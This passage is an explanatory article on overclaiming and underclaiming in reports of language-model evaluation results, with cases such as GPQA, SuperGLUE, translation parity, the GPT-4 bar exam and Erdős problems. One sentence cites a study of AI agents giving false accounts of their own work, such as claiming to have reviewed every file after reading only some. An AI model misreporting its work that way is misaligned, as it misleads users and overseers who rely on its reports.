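# Reporting what language models can do: overclaiming, underclaiming and the norms for evaluation results

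## From a test score to a claim about ability

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, and people use it to answer questions, write software and carry out longer pieces of work. In an evaluation, an evaluator gives the model a set of tasks and scores its outputs against some standard of success. Developers publish scores with each new model, and readers turn them into statements about what the model can do. This can lead to two errors. Overclaiming means describing a model or method as more able than the evidence supports, and underclaiming means describing or implying less ability than the evidence supports.

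### What an evaluation consists of

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A test item is a single question or problem. The prompt is the text the model receives, which consists of the item and any instructions for answering it. In a multiple-choice test, the model picks from a few options. An open-ended test allows many acceptable answers and is harder to mark. The grader, which marks the answers, can be a person, a few lines of code that compare the model's choice with an answer key, or a second language model with a marking scheme. Some evaluators also run the model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and memory and lets it take repeated steps. The score is the number the model obtains on given items in a given run, and the test conditions are everything about the run that can change the score.

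Organisations use different terms. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls an item a task and each attempt at it a trial. It runs several trials because outputs differ from one run to the next. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which comprises nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation" for what many others call a benchmark.

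Benchmarks began partly as a way to curb inflated claims. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) trace them to DARPA, the US defence research agency, which had funded early AI research based on promises that researchers did not keep. In the late 1980s the agency adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework, which combined a concrete problem, public data for building systems, and unseen data for scoring them. Scores on narrow tasks replaced talk about general intelligence. Freiesleben and Zezulka find it ironic that researchers have since returned to claims about general capabilities and now cite benchmark scores to support them.

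Developers, outside evaluation firms, government agencies and academic researchers all produce evaluations. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's federal industry department, notes that they disclose different things because their interests differ. A wider group acts on the results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the readers of evaluation reports. Regulators read them too. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues point out in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) that the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk, and developers of those models carry heavier obligations. Most of these readers did not run the test, so they depend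 on what someone else wrote about it. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, warns that decisions on regulation, funding and deployment already rest on questionable readings of benchmark results.

### Eighty-three out of a hundred

Suppose a developer gives a model 100 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and the model answers 83 correctly. The figure comes from an illustration by ISED. The questions resemble those of GPQA, a widely used benchmark of 448 four-option questions from experts in the three sciences. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who hold or are pursuing a PhD in the relevant field get 65% of GPQA right. Skilled non-experts get 34%, even with more than half an hour per question on average and free use of the web. Blind guessing yields 25%. So 83 looks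 like a strong result, and people will want to draw something from it. They could state any of the following, each broader than the one before:

- The model scored 83 on these 100 items in this run.
- It would score about 83% on similar items.
- It can answer graduate-level science questions.
- It reasons like a scientist.

Freiesleben and Zezulka give the logic of such a ladder in one line. Write M for the measurement, A for the extra assumptions and I for the inference that somebody wants to draw:

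M ∧ A → I

The measurement is the same, 83 out of 100, however broad the claim. Broader claims depend on additional assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence.

**The model scored 83 on these items in this run.** This is close to a plain record, but it assumes that the answer key is right and that the grader applied it properly. An evaluator can check both by rereading the transcripts. A score of 83 from a single run could come from a model that always gets the same 83 items right or from one that gets every item right about 83% of the time. NIST's *New Report* (2026) describes a group of models that averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of tasks, one of word problems about small tables and one on judging whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic tasks, the table problems produced more consistent results when the same question was repeated, but more variation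 from one question to another.

**It would score about 83% on similar items.** NIST separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the larger population of questions like them. Freiesleben and Zezulka express the same gap in terms of errors. Let f be the model, x a question and y its correct answer, and let ℓ be 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. The test yields the average error over its n items:

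R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) = 17/100 = 0.17

The claim concerns the error to expect on a fresh question from the same source:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

The test score can be treated as an estimate of the broader score if three conditions hold. The items must be independent of the model, which they are not if they appeared in its training data (contamination). They must be drawn independently from one source. There must also be enough of them. With 100 items, ISED puts the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of broader scores compatible with the result, at 74% to 89%.

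GPQA Diamond, the subset that developers most often report, contains only the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. A "similar" question is therefore one that would have passed the same filter. The score alone doesn't guarantee how well a model will do on ordinary questions from a graduate course, which haven't been filtered this way.

**It can answer graduate-level science questions.** This claim omits the answer options, the filter and the limited choice of topics. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this extrapolation, and it assumes that performance holds up across related problems and other ways of scoring. The format alone can change the score. A model that could answer 77 questions correctly and guessed at random on the other 23 would get about six more right by luck, for a total of about 83. Without the answer options, it would score 77.

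Salaudeen and colleagues work through this step for GPQA. If the claim covers only multiple-choice questions in GPQA's three sciences, they mainly ask whether the items cover those fields properly and whether the result carries over to other settings. For a claim about answering scientific questions in general, they also want evidence that GPQA accuracy predicts that ability, such as a correlation with scores on real graduate examinations. Their only evidence was the original GPQA paper, which reports no such correlation.

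Results from an older benchmark suggest that the worry is real but limited. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a large test of image recognition, by following the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their order stayed the same. A ranking can therefore hold on new test items even when the scores change, so judging which of two models is better at science requires weaker assumptions than judging how good either one is.

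**It reasons like a scientist.** Scientific reasoning is a construct, an ability that can't be observed directly and that a test can only infer from its effects. The claim needs an account of what scientific reasoning consists of and evidence that the score tracks it (construct validity). Salaudeen and colleagues find that this evidence is missing for GPQA, and that it remains unclear how far a high score reflects reasoning and how far it reflects specialised knowledge or memorised material. Scientists also choose problems, design experiments and notice when a result looks odd, and a hundred multiple-choice questions test almost none of this. Researchers nevertheless often report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities, as Kearns (2026) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

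Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow an image from the measurement theorist Michael Kane, in which the steps from a score to a claim about ability are spans of a bridge, and one failed span can bring down the inference. If the model saw the questions in training, the score no longer supports any claim beyond the fact that the model got that score on that test. A failure at a later step does less harm. A test that cannot establish scientific reasoning may still be good evidence of how well a model answers multiple-choice science questions, and Salaudeen and colleagues object to discarding a benchmark because it fails to support the most ambitious interpretation of its scores.

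### The same climb from a failure

Suppose that 12 of the 17 questions the model got wrong were in organic chemistry. A critic could report that the model failed these 12 items in this run, that it cannot do graduate chemistry, or that language models cannot do chemistry. These claims form a second ladder, with different assumptions from the first.

A model's recorded score depends on the answer key and the grader. For example, Anthropic describes a model that failed an evaluation as written even though it had found a better solution for the user.

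"It cannot do graduate chemistry" is a stronger claim than it may seem, because a capability is what a model can do under suitable conditions. A single success that was neither a lucky guess nor a memorised answer shows that the model can do the task at least sometimes, but a single failure shows only that it did not do so under the conditions of that run. To conclude that it cannot, the critic has to assume that a clearer prompt, more time to reason, a suitable tool or a second attempt would have made no difference. Adjusting such things so that a model shows the ability in question is called elicitation, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that without it evaluators may miss capabilities that a model has but does not display under default settings. The critic must also assume that the model tried, since a model that refuses a question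 about a toxic compound because of its safeguards gets the same zero as one that does not know the answer. Finally, the critic must assume that the items were not chosen because this model was known to fail on them.

The burden of proof is reversed for claims about dependability. One wrong answer refutes the claim that the model always gets chemistry right.

"Language models cannot do chemistry" is a claim about all language models. To conclude it from one model's failure, we have to assume that the tested model represents the rest, including the strongest ones available, and that they all share the cause of its failure. Freiesleben and Zezulka examine a comparable inference outside language models. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models that used surveys of about 4,200 families to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds had turned out. On a scale where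 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best models scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether a layoff had occurred.

The joint failure of 160 models to predict life outcomes does not show that life outcomes are unpredictable in principle. That conclusion would require a varied enough set of models, enough data and a record of everything relevant, and only the first condition was reasonably well met. The data had 12,942 variables but only 4,242 families, and later interviews turned up causes that the surveys had missed, such as the strong support outside the home that helped one child get better grades. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude only that predictions will very likely be poor with the data typically available. One model's 12 wrong answers in chemistry are far weaker evidence for a claim about what is possible in principle.

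### What counts as overclaiming and underclaiming

On these two ladders, overclaiming means making a broader claim about success than the evidence for its assumptions supports. Underclaiming means making an overly broad claim about failure in the same way, or denying a success that the evidence supports. Bowman (2021) introduced the newer term, "underclaiming", in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, for want of a better one. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) gives instructions for checking research papers that label a claim overstated when the results support only "a weaker or narrower version" of it. This test works for both errors. "The model always solves chemistry problems" can be too strong, and "language models fail at chemistry" can be too broad, regardless of the speaker's opinion of the technology.

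A claim should be judged by the evidence available when it is made. If a developer announces, based on the 83 alone, that its model reasons like a scientist, that is overclaiming, even if much better tests support the claim a year later. The same test can lead to both overclaiming and underclaiming, when an enthusiast quotes the 83 and a sceptic quotes the 12.

Other writers use "overclaiming" somewhat differently. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) applies it to exaggerated expectations of what AI tools will do to the world, which it finds among both enthusiasts and prophets of doom. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to models' false accounts of their own work, as when an AI agent reads some of the files in a collection and tells its user that it has reviewed them all. The errors on the two ladders, by contrast, are in people's accounts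 of models.

Both errors differ from lying, which depends on what the speaker believes. A developer who sincerely takes the 83 as proof of scientific reasoning overclaims without lying. It is also possible to deceive readers with a true statement, as when a developer publishes "83 out of 100" without mentioning that, to their knowledge, the model trained on the questions.

Honest measurement error is a separate problem. If the answer key marked two of the model's correct answers wrong, the true score was 85. The evaluator who reported 83, after reasonable checks and with suitable caution, reported the wrong number, but the claim was still in proportion to the evidence.

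Vagueness is another problem. "The model shows promising scientific ability" would fit a score of 60 as well as a score of 95, so hardly any result could prove it wrong, and a reader learns very little from it. A careful claim has definite limits. For example, *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) treats its scores as evidence of observed performance, not of underlying competence, although its title still uses the word "understanding".

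Reporting only the score is not always enough. A chemistry laboratory thinking of buying the model needs to know how well it would answer the laboratory's own questions, which requires an inference beyond its score of 83 on somebody else's questions in one run. Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt a procedure from educational testing in which evaluators state the intended inference, list the conditions it depends on, collect evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the inference until the evidence supports it. For the laboratory, that might mean writing a few dozen questions from its own work and running the model on them without answer options.

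## Overclaiming: how descriptions outrun results

A description can overstate a result through the name it gives an ability, the people it compares the model with, the verb it uses for what the model did, or the results it leaves out. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) describes 44 bad practices that stop short of fraud and sorts most of them into three families. Contamination lets test material influence the model. Cherry-picking means choosing rivals, settings or benchmarks because they make the model look better. Misreporting covers misleading accounts of the results, including "reification", which means treating a narrow benchmark as if it were the general ability. The list shows that these practices occur, but the paper doesn't estimate how often or claim that most reported performance is spurious.

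### A general ability inferred from a narrow test

In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its language model DeBERTa had beaten the human score on the SuperGLUE benchmark, and described this as "an important milestone toward general AI". SuperGLUE has eight tasks in English. In four, the model answers questions. In two, it judges whether one statement follows from another. In the other two, it identifies which sense of a word a sentence uses and what a pronoun refers to, respectively.

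Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, cite the announcement as a case of a benchmark score being treated as a measure of general ability. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. Its rooms follow no system, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues think the tasks in such benchmarks are about as arbitrary. The developers of GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, collected 30 proposals by informally surveying colleagues and chose among them largely on practical grounds, such as licensing and whether models still had room to improve, rather than deriving the tasks from an account of what understanding a language involves. GLUE had little on negation and nothing on pragmatics, the study of what speakers mean beyond their literal words.

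Raji and colleagues accept that a model that does well on all eight SuperGLUE tasks can use what it knows about English across eight different exercises. Claiming "language understanding" on that basis requires a reason to think that the eight exercises represent the rest of language understanding, and claiming "general AI" requires much more. Leech and colleagues would call both claims reification.

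Raji and colleagues also argue that no dataset could measure a general ability, because every dataset is finite and reflects its makers' choices. This stronger claim is harder to accept, because a sample can be informative about the whole without containing everything, as long as somebody can say what it is a sample of. SuperGLUE's makers could not, which is enough to invalidate Microsoft's inference. Raji and colleagues criticize how people built and described the benchmark, but they did not test DeBERTa on other tasks, so we don't know how much the model lacked. DeBERTa is also several generations old, and the case is now of interest as an example of this kind of mistake.

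### A flattering comparison with people

Developers often express a score as a comparison with humans, which is easier to grasp than a percentage. The result depends on which humans they pick and how they measure them. Leech and colleagues call weakening the rival in a comparison "nerfing", and they note that it can happen to human rivals too. It can also be unintentional.

In 2018, Hassan, Aue and colleagues announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that Microsoft's translation system had matched professional translators. Bilingual crowd workers read a Chinese sentence and one English translation, then rated from 0 to 100 how well the translation conveyed the meaning. Hassan and colleagues defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings of machine and human translations. They warned that the result might not extend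 to other languages or kinds of text, and published their data.

"Parity" suggests equality, but under this definition a machine achieves it whenever a test detects no difference, and an insensitive test will often miss one. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, used a more sensitive test. They asked professional translators to choose the more faithful of two translations, one human and one from Microsoft's system. When the translators saw single sentences, they favoured the human version in 86 of the 189 cases where they had a preference, which is consistent with chance. When they saw whole articles, they favoured it in 104 of 178, a statistically significant majority. Some errors only show up across sentences. In one six-sentence article about an app, the machine gave the app three different English names, each of which might seem acceptable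 on its own.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found a second problem. About half of the 2,001 Chinese sentences in the test set were themselves translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler and so easier for a machine to translate. Five judges ranked the human translations against Microsoft's and Google's. They ranked the human version significantly higher than Microsoft's on sentences originally written in Chinese. On sentences originally written in English, they ranked Microsoft's slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance. The two professional translators among the judges also saw a wider gap between human and machine than the three bilingual researchers did. When Toral and colleagues reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings using only the text of Chinese origin, the human translations were again rated higher. They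 also found grammatical errors and mistranslations in the human versions and suspected that inexperienced translators had produced some of them, perhaps by editing machine output. This would have lowered the standard the machine had to meet.

Toral and colleagues acknowledge that their study was small, with five judges and one language pair. But the two re-tests agree, and a joint reassessment by Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, traces the finding of parity to weaknesses in an evaluation design that the field considered best practice. Microsoft's team therefore overclaimed even though they followed accepted practice. Their result was true of parity as they had defined and measured it, but their abstract made the wider claim that quality was "at human parity" with professional translation, which went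 beyond a test in which judges saw only one sentence at a time.

Both the systems and the ways of evaluating them have changed since 2018, so the failure of that year's claim is poor evidence about the systems of 2026. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual contest that now uses whole documents, professional raters and deliberately difficult texts. According to *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), standard tests are close to saturation, and researchers sometimes claim "layman human parity" for widely used languages. Zouhar and colleagues deliberately collected 3,456 inputs that most leading models mistranslate, such as an English sentence about two male nurses that the models translate into Czech with a word for female nurses. They caution that the results do not indicate the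 quality a typical user gets.

The second case concerns the bar exam, which US law graduates must pass to practise. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored in roughly the top 10% of test takers on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source of that percentile. OpenAI's technical report gave no source, and the exam's administrators publish no official percentiles. The closest thing to a source was a footnote in a draft paper by the researchers who had run the simulation, and it referred to an unnamed chart available online.

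One such chart, for the February 2019 sitting in Illinois, does put GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 near the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February are there because they failed in July, and repeat takers score much lower. Martínez worked out where the same score would fall in other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July test takers | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
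| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's score is the same in every row. GPT-4 looks exceptional compared with people who sat the exam in February, but average overall and weak at writing compared with people who went on to qualify. The lower two rows depend on the assumption that scores follow a normal distribution, and VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who ran the original simulation reject Martínez's conclusion. Martínez reproduced their multiple-choice result but questioned how they had graded the essays. Even by Martínez's calculation, GPT-4 passes and does much better than its predecessor. The words "test takers" inflated the claim, because most readers would take them to mean everyone who sits the exam.

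### A loose word for what the model did

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which remain open. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

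Kevin Weil of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). On the website, "open" means only that Bloom does not know of a paper with a solution, and GPT-5 had located such papers. Weil deleted his post, and OpenAI employees who had spread the claim apologised.

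The error came from two small changes of wording. "Listed as open" became "previously unsolved", although a website can list a problem as open after someone has solved it. "Found" was ambiguous, since it can mean either looked up or worked out. A chapter by Sawhney and Sellke in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), published the following month, describes what appears to be the same work as "locating previously published solutions". This is still a useful result, because solutions to Erdős problems are scattered across decades of papers, and Bloom, who knows the field well, had missed these. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Terence Tao saw literature search as AI's most immediate use in mathematics at the time.

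Leech and colleagues classify overclaiming as a practice people do not commit by accident. This case makes that doubtful, because a false statement about a public list whose owner could correct it within hours looks more like carelessness than strategy.

Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, then used the correction to make a larger claim in the other direction, treating the blunder as the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier". But a false announcement is mainly evidence about the people who made it. The correction shows that the model did not achieve the claimed result on this occasion, and it provides very little evidence about what the next model will do.

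The next models did solve open problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) dates the first several AI proofs of Erdős problems to January 2026, three months after Weil's post, though mathematicians generally considered these problems easy. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge, using Anthropic's Claude, disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. In November he announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and released in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Weil's statement was still an overclaim, since nothing in October 2025 supported it, but anyone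 who concluded from its exposure that models would remain unable to solve open problems was wrong within months.

Imprecise wording can still mislead, even now that the real achievements are large. Liu notes that one problem AI "solved" in January, number 397 on Bloom's list, had appeared in a Chinese selection test for the Mathematical Olympiad in 2012. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, about half of them unverified. Within days it withdrew three and revised fourteen. On the day of release, it was accurate to say that OpenAI's model had written 722 manuscripts, but not that it had proved 722 theorems.

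Counting different kinds of contribution separately prevents some of this. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reproduces counts from a community register of AI work on Erdős problems that does so. The register lists 57 problems where AI worked with no significant human involvement and nobody had identified comparable earlier work, and another 24 where such work turned up afterwards. It also lists 116 problems under human-AI collaboration and 77 under literature search. Adding these counts together would repeat the 2025 mistake on a larger scale. The paper also describes a study that covered 700 problems marked open and classed 13 as addressed. Five of these seemed to be new solutions and eight were already in print, so 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proving things.

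### Selective benchmarks, baselines and charts

The fourth form can consist entirely of true statements. Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (July 2024) examined how companies present new models. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, it compared the model with GPT-4 on a range of benchmarks, and Opus scored higher, for example 84.9% to 67% on HumanEval, a programming test. The GPT-4 scores were from that model's launch a year earlier. OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where Chan could find results for both. Leech and colleagues list this example under "baseline hacking", which means choosing a weak model to compare against.

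Chan is more forgiving, because Anthropic's report mentioned the higher figures in a footnote and rivals update their models without publishing new scores. Chan also found Claude 3 slightly better in use, so the comparison may have reached the right conclusion despite its flaws.

The testing procedure can also favour one side. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a test of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. OpenAI had prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step before answering, but the scores beside it came from models that had not been prompted this way. GPT-4o scored 87.2% when tested in the same way as the others. The caption disclosed the method for GPT-4o but did not make clear that the other models had been tested differently. Leech and colleagues describe a similar mismatch at the launch of Gemini, where Google used the majority answer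 from 32 attempts at each problem in a set of school mathematics questions and compared the result with a GPT-4 Turbo score obtained without voting. A developer can also run a test many times and report the best run.

Leaving benchmarks out is harder to detect. OpenAI's post on GPT-4o covered six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3. Chan wonders whether GPT-4o did worse on the other four, but readers of the post had no way to check.

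A chart can make a small difference look large without changing the numbers. On MMLU, Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8% and the original GPT-4 scored 86.4%, a gap that Chan considers too small to mean much. The two bars would look the same on a chart whose axis begins at zero, but Claude 3 Opus's bar would be twice as tall as GPT-4's if the axis began at 86.

Leech and colleagues cite a figure on weak baselines from outside language models. Of the papers claiming that machine learning beats standard numerical methods for solving certain equations in physics, 79% had compared it with a weak version of those methods. They offer two explanations for such habits. Journals and conferences seldom publish negative results, so researchers have to declare their own results the best so far. And companies keep the outward forms of science while also pursuing customers and attention.

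### Self-reported scores against independent ones

With incentives like these, it is natural to suspect that developers inflate the numbers themselves. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, checked this for GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 hard science questions. It took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the published score with its own:

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) |
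|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

The standard error indicates how far Epoch AI's own figure might be off by chance. None of the eight differences is larger than its standard error, so none is close to statistically significant. Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare.

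The data rule out large inflation on this test better than small inflation. With standard errors of this size, the comparison for a single model would detect inflation only if the published score were about four to six points too high. Six of the eight published scores are above Epoch AI's. If each score were equally likely to be above or below, six or more would be above about one time in seven, so that alone is weak evidence that published scores run high. However, Mistral's figure came from an outside evaluator whose result the company endorsed. Without it, six of seven are higher, which would happen by chance about one time in sixteen. These numbers are compatible with a habitual boost of a point or so, or with no boost.

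Epoch AI lists further limits. It tested one model per developer on one benchmark, GPQA, using models released from 2023 to 2025, and it treated its own scores as correct. Outsiders can easily rerun GPQA, which gives developers a reason to report their scores accurately. Their scores on private tests could be less reliable.

Still, the comparison fits Chan's observation that specific claims about benchmark performance are almost always correct while headline claims often mislead. Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score, and professional translators reproduced Microsoft's finding for single sentences. Neither overclaim depended on a false score. Rerunning every benchmark in a press release and confirming the scores would not have revealed anything wrong with the phrase "an important milestone toward general AI".

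### The argument that overclaiming harms the field

Many critics of hype take its harm as obvious. Spelled out, the argument has several steps:

1. People overstate what models can do often enough to matter.
2. Other people believe the overstatements and act on them.
3. As a result, organisations deploy models carelessly, researchers work on the wrong things, the field loses credibility, and forecasts go wrong.

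There is good evidence that overstatement happens, and the cases above include some of the largest companies in the field. The evidence about how often it happens is much weaker. The 79% figure comes from a neighbouring field, and Epoch AI's comparison suggests that scores, at least, are mostly sound.

It is easier to document that people believed an overclaim than that they acted on it. Martínez lists news outlets and legal scholars who repeated the 90th-percentile claim and discussed what it meant for the legal profession. Chan's claim that people use benchmark figures to decide which model to adopt is plausible, but Chan offers no data to support it.

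Martínez argues that inflated estimates could lead lawyers, judges and people representing themselves to rely on AI when they shouldn't, resulting in misapplied law and poor representation, but does not measure whether this happens. Raji and colleagues point to commercial facial recognition systems that worked less well for some groups, a difference that overall accuracy figures often hid. This is evidence that a bad product can have good average accuracy, but it doesn't establish that anyone bought the product because of that average.

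The case that benchmarks redirect research is stronger. Raji and colleagues describe how chess drew AI researchers of the 1960s towards methods for searching possible moves, at the expense of other problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), a poor result on a 1987 speech benchmark helped bring on a long decline in AI funding, and a success on ImageNet in 2012 started the deep learning boom. But these episodes show that benchmarks are influential whether or not people make exaggerated claims about them. Redirecting research isn't always a mistake, either. Raji and colleagues accept that deep learning would not have taken off without ImageNet, one of the two benchmarks they criticise most.

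Overclaiming can damage the credibility of later work. Hassan and colleagues, whose announcement of human parity in machine translation was itself an overclaim, remarked in the same paper that such claims provoke negative reactions from researchers and users. They found this understandable because earlier announcements had proved too optimistic. It is less clear how much of the public's distrust comes from hype. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that people regard machine translation as unreliable possibly because a single serious error is enough to break their trust, which would happen even if nobody exaggerated.

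Both an overclaim and its exposure can lead to bad forecasts. Someone who believed Weil's post in October 2025 thought, prematurely, that AI was already solving old open problems on its own. Someone who took the retraction as a sign that this was far off made a worse error, because the unit distance result came seven months later. Toral and colleagues also went too far when they ended their re-test by saying they were confident that human translators would find work "for many years to come". A study of one system and one language pair could not support that, whatever has happened to translators since. These few cases don't show how much exaggeration shifts forecasts in general.

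## Underclaiming: how reports of failure mislead

An accurate report of a failure can mislead readers just as an accurate score can. Bowman argued this about natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies programs that handle human language. By 2021, NLP researchers had spent several years finding that systems with impressive benchmark scores broke easily, and many had become wary of hype. Bowman thought some had overcorrected, and collected published papers that implied the best systems were much weaker than they were. Bowman notes that overclaiming is usually about one's own methods, while underclaiming is often about someone else's.

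### Old failures cited as current

In 2017, Jia and Liang tested systems on SQuAD, a benchmark in which a model reads a passage and answers questions about it. They used a simple program to add a misleading sentence to each passage, which fooled many of the best systems but not people. Researchers kept citing the result for years. In an award-winning 2020 paper, Linzen used it to support the claim that "current deep learning systems" behave unpredictably on material unlike their training data.

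Between those two papers, the field had adopted pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large body of general text. Bowman compared the best system from the 2017 study with two pretrained ones. AddSent and AddOneSent are the two altered versions of the test, and the scores run from 0 to 100 according to how closely the model's answers match the correct ones:

| Test | ReasoNet Ensemble (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) |
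|---|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| AddSent | 39 | 64 | 69 |
| AddOneSent | 50 | 72 | 77 |

On AddSent, the 2017 system fell 61 points short of a perfect score and the 2019 system fell 31 points short. Using the 2017 figures in 2020 to describe current systems therefore made the problem look about twice as large as it was. But XLNet-Base still lost 20 points when the misleading sentence was present, so Linzen could have made a milder version of the same claim with up-to-date numbers.

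Bowman then checked the age of the models studied in research on models' weaknesses. He took a random sample of ten papers analysing pretrained models from the 2021 meeting of NAACL, a leading NLP conference. None of the ten studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, which came out in autumn 2018. The median delay between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years. At EMNLP, another conference later that year, it was two years.

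Some delay is reasonable, because careful analysis takes time and researchers often want a familiar model so that they can reproduce earlier effects. But someone who surveys the literature will then compare the successes of the newest models with the weaknesses of much older ones. Bowman also thinks the BERT-only papers could easily have included newer models, using almost the same analysis. On SuperGLUE's test of what a pronoun refers to, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa got 96%. Microsoft exaggerated what DeBERTa's scores meant, but a reader who knew only the BERT papers would have greatly underestimated what newer models could do.

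In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) later measured the delay on a much larger scale. They used a language model to find 18,574 papers that tested named language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They could place the models from 12,668 of these papers on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the strongest model available at the time of testing, or about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year.

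The size of the gap is uncertain because few papers report when their tests took place. Gringras and Salahshoor usually had to assume that testing happened six months before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a test date and a model they could place, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured the age of the models instead of their ability. In early 2023 the average medical study came out about four months after the newest model it named, and by spring 2026 the delay had grown to about eighteen months. The median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier. The choice of model seems to explain this lag better than the slowness of trials does. Of the trials that named a model, 62% used one from a family that its developer had stopped updating. The remaining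 trials, of which there were only 22, were no further behind than other kinds of study.

A study of an old model can still be right, since a stronger model might fail the same task. According to *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of 40 publications, the problem arises when authors word a conclusion as if it described present ability although their evidence comes from a much older system. Such wording is common, as Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. That figure includes favourable conclusions, so it is not a rate of underclaiming. They also looked for evidence that papers with negative conclusions test weaker models than papers with positive ones, and did not find it.

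### An argument about meaning taken as a forecast

Some underclaims start from a philosophical argument. In 2020 Bender and Koller argued that training a model only on text "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". They use "meaning" for a relation between language and something outside it, such as that between the word "cat" and cats. Text-only training supplies words but not the things they refer to, so they conclude that it can't teach a model this relation. Bowman finds the argument convincing under some common definitions of meaning, but not all.

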